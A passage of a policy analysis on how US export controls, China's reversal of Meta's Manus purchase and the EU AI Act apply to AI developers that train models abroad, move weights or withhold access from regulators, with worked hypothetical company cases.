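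A separate exemption covered closed models built from open ones, provided the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the 10 per cent refers to the original model's training, a company that started from the same open model could add 3 × 10^25 operations and keep the new model closed without the control applying to it.

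These exemptions meant that the threshold could change. They also used compute as a measure of capability, so a developer with unusually efficient methods might not have needed a licence to export a closed model more capable than any open one.

### Where the weights could go

BIS would refuse a licence by default unless the weights were going to one of 18 allied destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan or the United Kingdom. Singapore, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list. The same default applied to a company in a listed destination if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

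Many companies would not have needed to apply for a licence. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contains an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 destinations receive weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The companies had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security guidelines, although BIS delayed compliance with those guidelines until January 2026.

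A Californian developer could therefore have moved its own weights to its own secure data centre in Brazil without asking BIS. A Brazilian company would have needed a licence even to store the same weights in Paris, because it could not use the exception. BIS would not have presumed a refusal in that case, since France was on the list.

### Weights that a developer trains abroad

If the control had covered only weights leaving the United States, a developer could have avoided it by training elsewhere. BIS tried to prevent this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS already used such a rule to control advanced chips from foreign factories.

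The version for weights, section 734.9(l), treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. It applied to weights above the threshold if a plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, had produced them and was itself a controlled chip or computer under US export law. The rule applied regardless of the weights' destination, and it still applied after they were fine-tuned or compressed by storing each number less precisely.

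This gave the United States a claim over a developer that had no American staff, customers or owners. The claim depended on the chips, so it would have failed if the developer trained on hardware outside US export law. Such hardware may have been hard to find. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei risked violating US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

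BIS also added a "red flag" for cloud providers that helped train a covered model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 allied destinations. A red flag is a warning sign that should make a business investigate before going ahead. If the customer later exported the weights without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. This check did not cover developers that trained models in their own data centres, because no cloud provider was involved.

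### A training run in Malaysia

Suppose a Californian developer moves its headquarters to Singapore, with no parent company elsewhere, and rents 25,000 Nvidia H100s in Malaysia. It plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and does not ask for permission. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, the run takes about 25 weeks. Suppose also that BIS is enforcing the rule and that no open model is as large.

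The developer might have trouble getting access to the chips. They have a combined rating of about 396 million TPP, and the rule's exception for small orders allowed each buyer only 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A supplier would need a licence to send the rest to Malaysia, unless BIS had approved the data centre through its process for trusted operators. But the operator may have imported its chips before the rule applied, so this example assumes it has them lawfully.

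The operator now faces the red flag, because Singapore is not on the list. The operator asks whether the developer intends to export the model, and the developer says no. The guidance seems to require nothing further unless the operator has reason to doubt the answer.

The developer can then train the model without breaking the weight control, because ECCN 4E091 required a licence to export weights, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, but not to produce them. When the run ends, the weights come under US export law because they exceed the threshold and were produced on controlled chips. They can still stay on the Malaysian servers for years without a licence.

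If the developer copies the weights to its head office in Singapore, it needs a US export licence. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial, and the exception for allied companies doesn't help, because the developer is now based in Singapore. The developer would also need a licence to give the file to a bank in Kuala Lumpur, because that would be a transfer within Malaysia. But it could let the same bank use the model over the internet, since BIS imposed no new restrictions on that kind of access. It could also publish the weights, which would take them out of ECCN 4E091 even though anyone in Beijing could then download them.

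Moving its headquarters hurts this developer more than moving the training. If it had stayed in California and trained in Malaysia, it could have used the exception to send the weights to its own secure servers in Singapore. Choosing Malaysia over Japan also matters, because a Japanese data centre that had received its chips under the allied exception would have certified that it would not rent them to train covered models for companies based outside the listed destinations. The data centre would have had to turn the Singapore developer away unless BIS agreed, whatever the developer said about exporting the weights.

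### Why the government withdrew the control

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS said the rule put unnecessary burdens on industry, caused diplomatic tension with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status, and stifled American innovation (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*).

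The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. A developer that exported covered weights without a licence during that time technically broke the rule, but BIS could hardly punish the developer after publicly promising not to enforce it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the exception for allied companies, as Holland & Knight report. BIS states in the remote-access rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

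The government's reasons for abandoning the controls are more convincing for the worldwide chip licence than for the weight control. According to BIS, no model met the weight criteria in January 2025, so the weight control had placed little burden on anyone when the government abandoned it. American companies could also have used the exception to store weights abroad. The diplomatic complaint applies to both controls because BIS used the same list of allies for each, but BIS could have shortened or dropped the list and kept the weight control. It kept other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it retained an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

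BIS made the best case for keeping a weight control in 2025. Exported chips stay in one place, where inspectors may be able to find them, but nobody can reliably recall a file once others have copied it. The 2026 rule strengthens this argument in one respect, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent enough chips to train a model could skip training if it obtained the finished weights of an American one. It would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer if it had only a modest number of users.

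American developers have commercial reasons to guard weights that were expensive to produce, and a licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. The AI Diffusion Rule's storage conditions might have made theft harder, but they applied to weights that companies sent abroad, not to those kept on a poorly protected server in California. A domestic security requirement would probably do more than an export licence to prevent accidental leaks and theft. The licence would be more useful against a developer that chose to sell its weights or take them abroad.

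### What still restricts a transfer

No US export rule now seems to require a licence for model weights as such, but some general rules may still apply. American export law covers all items of US origin, according to Mondaq, and it prohibits supplying certain military and weapons users and companies on the Entity List. A developer that sent unpublished weights from Texas to one of these recipients could therefore be breaking the law, although it is unclear how BIS would apply these older rules to weights.

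BIS also warned foreign companies, in a May 2025 policy statement described by Mondaq, that they could be added to the Entity List for training a model for a company based in China if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning concerns the training and its purpose, so it applies even if the weights never cross a border.

The 2026 data-centre control indirectly restricts some transfers because it also counts permitted customers that provide models to companies in the restricted countries, as WilmerHale notes. It does not apply when a developer in Texas makes the same transfer from American servers.

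For weights trained abroad, the most important change is the removal of section 734.9(l). The hypothetical developer in Singapore could now copy its weights from Malaysia to its head office without a licence, and could probably sell them to most foreign buyers. American law still covers the chips, but BIS no longer claims jurisdiction over the weights merely because those chips produced them.

### Keeping the weights at home

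Even if fully enforced, the control would not have addressed withholding. A developer could have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in Texas, kept the weights on its own servers and refused to show them to any official. This would not have violated ECCN 4E091, because the developer had not transferred anything. The entry did not require it to report the training run or submit the model for testing. BIS would have learned about the model from a licence application, if the developer made one.

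Detecting an unlicensed transfer would also have been difficult. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes with no customs inspection. The chance of a penalty would have depended heavily on cloud providers, employees and intelligence agencies, and a developer could have avoided cloud providers by using its own machines.

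The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The maximum civil fine rises with the value of the transaction, but a developer that copies its own weights to its own foreign server receives no payment for them. Unless BIS could persuade a court to value the transfer by what the model is worth, it could fine the developer no more than $374,474 per violation, the fixed maximum since January 2025. That is trivial compared with the cost of training, although executives who acted wilfully could still face prison.

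BIS never brought a case under the control, so nobody can tell from experience whether it would have deterred developers. An absence of unlicensed exports in early 2025 would not be evidence of deterrence either, because BIS believed there were no covered weights to export.

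## China's order to undo the sale of Manus after its move to Singapore

American officials never used the weight control against anyone, but China acted against an AI company that had already left the country. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore nine months earlier. Both companies complied, even though Manus was legally a Singapore company and Meta's main services were already banned in China. By September Manus was independent again.

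### The move and the sale

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with limited supervision. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, released it in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture-capital firm. The US Treasury asked questions about the investment, and Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). The company seems to have left China at least partly to satisfy the US government.

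Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025 and took its key engineers with it. It also drastically cut its Chinese team and stopped serving customers in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 29 December, Meta announced it was buying Manus. Neither company disclosed the price, which Reuters put at about $2 billion.

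On 8 January 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesman said that the government would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. In March the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, then barred them from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that the foreign-investment review office had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw it.

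The deal was four months old by then. Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and its executives had joined Meta's AI team, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing sends warning on ‘de-Chinaing’ by blocking sale of Singapore-based AI firm*. Manus's investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture-capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, had received their payouts. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, called the decision "largely symbolic" because the money and the technology had already changed hands, though she turned out to be wrong about the money.

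### How the companies undid the deal

Meta started by separating the two companies' data. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta also told its staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems. Customers could still connect Manus to Meta's advertising tools that month.

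The company then needed a buyer. The founders explored raising about $1 billion towards a buyback, and by 19 June the original investors were planning a $2 billion buyback, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, the Portuguese broadcaster's summary of Financial Times reporting, gives the terms as of August. Manus's managers and most of its former investors would buy the company back at about the same valuation as in Meta's purchase. Benchmark would not take part, and Tencent would acquire most of Benchmark's former stake, becoming the largest shareholder but holding less than half the shares. Regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the plan.

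Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon operate independently, and on 1 September that it was doing so. Some users had to back up and restore their data, and some temporarily lost access.

On 8 October Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors including Tencent took part, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* values the company at $4 billion after the round. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that the investors had repaid Meta and that Chinese capital now dominated the company's ownership.

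Another unnamed source in the same article says the exit bans have also ended. *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, provides some independent support, reporting that both men attended Manus's latest product launch in Singapore. In December, Xiao was still chief executive and Manus had more than a hundred employees in Singapore, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

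### The law behind the order

The Commerce Ministry's review in January covered export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. All three concern what leaves China, so they could have applied to Manus's move as well as its sale. The April order instead used China's security review of foreign investment, in which the government decides whether a foreign buyer may acquire a business. The mechanism was 15 years old, but China had never before publicly announced a verdict under it, according to Liu Xu, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by The Straits Times.

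China applied a rule about foreign investment in China when Meta, an American company, bought Manus, a Singapore one. It is not obvious why the rule should cover that purchase, but Beijing evidently thought it was enough that Manus's founders, engineers and early technology came from China. Its claim was easier to understand when it made Didi, China's leading ride-hailing service, reverse its 2021 listing on the New York Stock Exchange. China has since stopped the Japanese group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, for $5.4 billion. That business includes operations in China, which the parties may leave out of the sale, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Meta and Manus could not do the same because Manus's connection to China lay in its origins and its people.

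China restricts the export of technologies on an official list, which would have given Beijing a way to challenge the relocation itself. According to a digest published with Caixin's article, two Chinese lawyers think parts of Manus's technology may be on the list, though the digest is AI-generated and should be read with some caution. Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm pointed to software that learns users' preferences and personalises what they see. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners mentioned the parts of the agent that interpret requests, plan the work and call other tools. Zhan thought moving the code to Singapore could have triggered regulatory oversight, even though Manus had no foundation model of its own.

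However, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering adding AI agents to the next version of its export-control list, to close what RTP calls a legal gap. If the existing list clearly covered Manus, there would be no gap. The US government weakened its own case in the same way when it said in 2023 that it was still considering how to regulate rented chips. The lawyers' theory is possible, but Beijing had good reason to rely on its foreign-investment power instead, because that power did not require it to show that any particular code was on a list.

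### Whether Beijing had approved the move

Semafor says that Manus "reportedly managed to secure approval for the move from Beijing", but does not name the agency or the terms. It adds that Chinese regulators were probably wary of the move at the time. If the report is right, Manus got permission before it left rather than relocating unilaterally, and its offence was selling itself to an American buyer less than six months later.

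The other account treats the move as part of a scheme to escape Chinese regulation. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese state media criticised the deal as a case of a company going abroad to wash off its origins. The lawyers quoted by Caixin also think the relocation may have been a breach, because Manus would have taken restricted technology with it. On this account, Beijing had a complaint against Manus from July 2025, and the sale only prompted it to act.

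The two accounts could both be true. One agency could have agreed to a change of headquarters without anyone licensing the export of the code. Officials could also have approved the move assuming that the company's existing owners would keep it. State media's charge of evasion is not a denial that Beijing gave some form of approval.

Whichever account is right, the order was directed at the sale. According to Global Times, the decision prohibits foreign investment in the acquisition and requires the parties to revoke it. It does not require Manus to return to China, and Manus has kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing objected to the American buyer rather than to Manus's business. Kam's explanation fits the outcome better than the idea that Beijing was punishing the company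 for leaving. The case therefore gives little direct evidence of how China would treat an AI company that moved without permission but never sold itself.

### Why Meta and Manus complied

Singapore would probably not have enforced China's order. In November 2026 its Ministry of Home Affairs said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies operating there to take them into account, according to AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). The ministry was talking about Megaspeed, the company suspected of sending American chips to China, and an order to reverse a purchase is not an export control. But it would be odd for Singapore to refuse to enforce foreign chip controls while forcing a local company to obey a foreign order about its shares.

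Beijing's strongest leverage was its control over Manus's executives. Xiao and Ji had gone to Beijing when summoned in March, and by the time of the order they could not leave. Khawaja thought that restricting the executives' movement, and perhaps forcing them to resign from Meta, was the only leverage Beijing had left. Meta could have kept Manus, but Manus's two most important people would have had to run the American subsidiary from China, if the authorities let them work for it at all.

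Accounts differ on how much leverage China had over Meta itself. The Straits Times says it had little, because Facebook and Instagram are already banned in China. Semafor points out that Meta still earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China, presumably from Chinese companies that sell to customers abroad. Beijing could tell those companies to advertise elsewhere, but it does not seem to have threatened this publicly. Meta did not explain its decision beyond saying that the purchase had complied with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution".

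Complying was also fairly cheap for Meta, because the buyers were willing to refund roughly what it had paid. Several were Chinese investors whose large interests in China gave them good reason to help Beijing get the result it wanted. If no one had offered to buy Manus, Meta would have had to choose between defying the order and writing off $2 billion, and it might have resisted for longer. Manus had a reason to cooperate too, because regulators assured it, according to the Financial Times, that its business would not suffer once the deal was undone to the regulators' satisfaction.

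### What the order cost

None of the reports mentions a fine. Like a return order in child-abduction law, the decision was meant to restore the earlier position. On its own, such an order is a weak deterrent. Suppose a sale brings the owners a gain of G, and the authority manages to reverse it with probability q. Let C be whatever the reversal costs them beyond losing that gain, such as legal fees and months of disruption. The owners then expect to gain (1 − q)G − qC, so the prospect of a reversal deters them only if

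C > G(1 − q)/q.

If C is zero, selling is worthwhile unless reversal is certain, because a reversal only returns the owners to where they started. With a gain of $1 billion and an even chance of reversal, C would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the sale. If the chance of reversal were 90 per cent, about $111 million would be enough. A state that relies on restorative orders must therefore either reverse nearly every forbidden deal or make reversal costly for the owners.

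China put pressure on the founders, Xiao and Ji, by barring them from leaving the country. The restrictions began in March and were still in place in mid-August, when Beijing was reportedly planning to lift them. An exit ban penalizes founders personally for as long as it lasts, but this one worked only because Xiao and Ji were in China. If they had stayed in Singapore in March, Beijing would have had much less leverage. Other founders in their position may now hesitate to answer a summons.

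The financial damage seems smaller than people expected. In June The Straits Times described Manus as a cautionary tale for Chinese entrepreneurs. Four months later investors valued it at $4 billion. That figure includes about $500 million of new money, so the existing shares were worth around $3.5 billion, or 75 per cent more than in the buyback. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute warns against comparing a valuation on paper with the $2 billion in cash that Meta paid. The business had also grown, so it might have been worth even more without the interruption. Still, the order does not seem to have destroyed the company's value. Meta suffered the clearest losses, because it had spent months integrating a product it then had to give up.

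The order also did not fully reverse the sale's effects. It was meant to keep an American company from buying Manus, but the American investor Benchmark seems to have kept its profit, because it had already received its share of Meta's money and took no part in the buyback. Figures in Caixin's digest suggest that Benchmark's shares roughly quadrupled in value in the eight months between its investment, when Manus was worth $500 million, and Meta's purchase. Tencent and the other Chinese buyers had to put their money back in.

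The technology was even harder to return. According to a person quoted in The Straits Times, Manus had shared its code with Meta by April, and Meta had built it into its own services. The separation in June stopped further exchanges of data, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned, and Beijing has no obvious way to check whether Meta kept a copy of the code. The same article warned that refunding Meta could leave it with critical technology for free. This may be roughly what happened, although code for an agent that changes every few months loses its value quickly.

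### How far the case applies to model weights

Manus's agent runs on models that other companies have trained, and Manus does not own a large AI model itself. Lee says its value lies in making those models more useful and cheaper to run. After the order in April, Kam asked, "What actually moves offshore when an AI company moves offshore?" Manus moved its headquarters, some engineers and the code for its agent. It did not move a training run that any law regulated, and it had no frontier model's weights to withhold.

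The order would have been harder to enforce if Manus had trained a frontier model in Beijing, moved the weights to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta. The same order could have returned the shares to Chinese investors and the founders to their old jobs, but Meta could have kept a copy of the weights and continued using the model internally. The weights would also have stayed useful without the people who made them, whereas Meta had bought Manus largely for a team and a product that needed constant work.

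Meta also announced the sale publicly, and the Commerce Ministry responded ten days later. A developer that quietly moved a training run abroad would give the authorities no such notice, and if it did not plan to sell, they would have no deal to reverse. They could still pressure founders who returned to China, but only if they knew about the training run and the founders thought the trip was worth the risk.

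### The effect on other Chinese start-ups

In the weeks before the Manus order, the NDRC and other Chinese agencies told AI start-ups including Moonshot AI and StepFun to reject American capital unless they had explicit approval, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times. Regulators decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance. These restrictions take effect much earlier than an order to undo a sale, because a start-up that never takes American money is less likely to end up with an American owner.

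Semafor, citing The Information, reported that after the order Moonshot AI, StepFun and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling the overseas holding companies through which foreigners can invest in them. This is the best available evidence that the case deterred anyone, but it isn't very strong. The companies were only considering the change, and two of the three had just received direct instructions about foreign capital, so they might have reached the same conclusion without the Manus case.

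Manus is building a team to develop products for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. The 17 jobs it advertised on the day of its October funding announcement were all in Beijing. Kam describes the episode as a restructuring that tied the company more closely to Beijing. Beijing therefore got more from Manus than its order had formally required.

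Some analysts think Manus handled its exit badly. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies usually build a Singapore identity as a deliberate strategy, whereas Manus left China in a hurry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale to Meta "quite bold" and thought anyone in the field would have known it risked angering Beijing. On this view, Chinese founders can still move to Singapore if they do so gradually and do not sell to an American technology giant within months.

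This seems the more plausible explanation of what Beijing was trying to prevent, since it let Manus stay in Singapore. It is less reassuring for a founder who hopes to sell. Waiting two years might make a deal look less like an escape, but the founders and the technology would still have come from China, and Beijing has not said how long a company must be away before the government loses interest. Some founders may decide the risk is worth taking after seeing what happened to Xiao, who was unable to leave China for at least five months and now runs a company that investors value at twice what Meta paid.

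## The EU AI Act and providers that train abroad or refuse access

China had leverage over Manus because two founders had returned to Beijing, but the European Union's leverage over AI developers depends on their European customers. Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the Union has the same duties wherever it trained the model. It can avoid them by staying out of the European market, and perhaps also by never releasing the model. The European Commission enforces these duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that breaks them or refuses to let officials examine its model.

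### Training abroad and selling in Europe

Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, and neither this definition nor Article 2's market test depends on where the model is trained.

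Suppose Alder, an AI company in Paris, moves a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP to Canada and plans to sell the model in the EU. The run uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, it takes about 21 weeks and passes the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days.

Article 52 requires Alder to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Alder could work out the size of the run when it booked the chips, so it probably can't wait until day 43 to notify. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify when they commit resources to a run, before training starts, though they also want the EU to clarify how certain a developer has to be that it will pass the threshold. Under their proposal, Alder would have to notify the Commission before it started training in Canada.

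Alder may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

If Alder also moves its headquarters to Toronto, it will have to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market there. Article 54 requires this of providers outside the EU, except providers of open-source models without systemic risk. The representative gives officials a local contact, but the Commission can fine only the provider. To collect a fine, the Commission would probably need Alder to have offices, bank accounts or money owed by customers in Europe, because courts elsewhere are often unwilling to enforce a foreign government's penalties.

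Alder also can't look for a more lenient regulator inside the Union, because the Commission alone enforces the model rules. The Act therefore doesn't need an equivalent of the EU rule on export licences that another member state has refused.

### Leaving the market or keeping the model inside

Now suppose Birch, a Californian company, trains a model of the same size and decides not to offer it in Europe. Birch is then not a provider of that model under the Act, so it does not have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative or give anyone access, however dangerous the model may be to Europeans.

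The withdrawal has to be fairly complete. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission's examples include access over the internet, a public download and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. A free trial for Europeans would probably count, and a restricted release to a few companies might too if one of them were in the EU.

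Leaving also does not cancel earlier breaches. Suppose Birch had sold an older model in the EU, refused a request for documents about it in November 2026, and left in March 2027. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing breach ends. The Commission could still fine Birch in 2031, although Birch might have no assets left in Europe by then.

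Birch might instead keep the model for its own use. The Commission still treats such a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. On that view, Birch would be covered if it used the model to screen job applicants in Dublin. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

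The harder case is a model that Birch uses only to write code and design its next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. Some of the provisions that might cover internal use concern AI systems, meaning the products built around a model. One such provision covers systems whose output is used in the Union. Two exceptions could exclude internal use. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

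Birch would have trouble with the first exception, because a company that uses a model to build commercial products faster is hardly using it solely for science. The second suits Birch better, because if it never markets the model, it can argue that all its use of the model happens before marketing. The Commission could reply that the exception covers a stage of development and that a model in daily use for two years has left that stage. It could also cite the recital under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Birch seems to have the stronger argument as long as the model affects nothing outside the company, since the duties fall on providers and the usual definition of a provider requires placing the model on the market.

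This gap is serious because a developer that uses its best model to build the next one may never need to sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The Commission could learn something about Birch's internal model if Birch sold that model's successor in Europe. The Commission can ask the provider of a marketed model for any information it needs to assess compliance, which might include how an earlier model helped to train the marketed one. This power would not entitle officials to test the earlier model themselves.

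### What the Commission may ask to see

Withholding is a breach only for a provider that the Act covers, such as Alder. The Commission can begin by requesting information. Article 91, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* page, lets it ask for the technical documents that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance.

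If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate the model itself. A provider that holds back its documents therefore makes an evaluation easier to justify. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists a second ground for an evaluation, which is to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The AI Office must consult the board of member states before an evaluation. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

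Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. An API lets outside software send a model questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the access may explicitly include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the provider's employees have.

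Through an API, an evaluator sees only the model's output after any safety filtering. An evaluator who has the weights can examine the calculations that produced an answer, or retrain the model slightly to see what it would do without its safeguards. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

Alder could offer to let evaluators access the weights on its own secure servers, since the regulation does not expressly entitle the Commission to a copy. If the Commission insisted on a transfer to machines in Brussels, Alder could reply that access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and that a second copy could also be stolen. The Commission would then have to explain why testing on Alder's servers was not good enough. One possible reason is that Alder could interfere with a test run on machines it controls.

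Alder might also argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act never granted. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot extend it, and the Act names source code but not weights. This argument looks weak because Article 92 gives source code only as an example, its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and it would be odd to give officials access to a model but not to its weights. Still, the Court of Justice would have to settle the matter, and a provider could litigate to gain time.

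Alder must provide access by the date in the Commission's decision, wherever the weights are stored. It can give access to a server in Canada as easily as to one in Lyon. If Alder refuses, though, the Commission can't send anyone into a Canadian data centre without Canada's help.

### What a refusal costs

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The ceiling is the higher of 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year and €15 million:

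maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million).

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15 per cent of a year's sales. If Alder's turnover is €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million, which is 3 per cent. For small and mid-sized companies, many other fines under the Act are capped at the lower of two amounts, but fines under Article 101 are not.

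Because the turnover is worldwide, Alder can't shrink the fine by booking its sales in Toronto. The use of the previous year's turnover may help it, though, because that figure understates the size of a company that is growing quickly. If Alder had sales of €5 billion last year and €20 billion this year, the ceiling is €150 million. Article 101 also refers to the provider's own turnover without saying whether a parent company's sales count, so a group that placed its model on the market through a subsidiary with few sales might claim that the ceiling was €15 million. The Court might well reject this claim, since EU competition law generally treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking.

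Whether €600 million is enough depends on what Alder gains by refusing. Suppose it earns €1 billion a year from the model in Europe and knows that an evaluation would lead the Commission to take the model off the market. If refusing delays that by a year, Alder gains €1 billion and pays at most €600 million, so refusing is profitable even if the maximum fine is certain. A developer with a turnover of €100 million and annual European profits of €10 million would expect to lose money from the same delay if it thought the chance of paying the full €15 million was above two-thirds.

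Imposing a fine also takes time. The Commission has to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The case can survive long delays because each formal request restarts the five-year time limit, up to ten years in total, and time spent in court doesn't count.

Losing the European market would hurt Alder more. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Alder could comply by closing its European accounts, unless it had published the weights. A provider that ignored the request would risk another fine.

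In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It may do so if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This would remove the profit from stalling in the example above. But a refusal to hand over weights doesn't itself show such a risk, so the Commission would need other evidence, which may be what the provider is withholding.

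The legal basis for interim measures is also less secure than the basis for access to weights. Article 101 authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings, and a temporary sales ban is hard to describe as either. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a restriction and that the new rule only sets the timing, but the new rule provides for orders rather than the requests to providers described in Article 93.

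### Daily penalties for the chatbot but not for the model

The Commission can't impose a penalty on a model provider for each day it refuses access, although some other EU laws allow daily penalties. Article 101 does mention a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. But the sentence that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. The other references are probably left over from drafting, and a court would be unlikely to let the Commission impose daily penalties based on them.

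A longer refusal can still raise the fine, but only up to the ceiling of €600 million. A one-year refusal therefore costs Alder at most about €1.6 million a day, and a three-year refusal at most about €0.5 million a day. The Commission might make a new request and fine a second refusal, though the Act doesn't provide for this and Alder would argue that it was being fined twice for one breach.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 101 unchanged but introduced running penalties for certain AI systems, including most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Alder sells a chatbot based on its model, the chatbot is such a system, and the AI Office can impose daily payments on Alder to make it submit to an investigation of the chatbot, answer a formal demand for information, admit inspectors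 to its premises in the Union, or make corrections.

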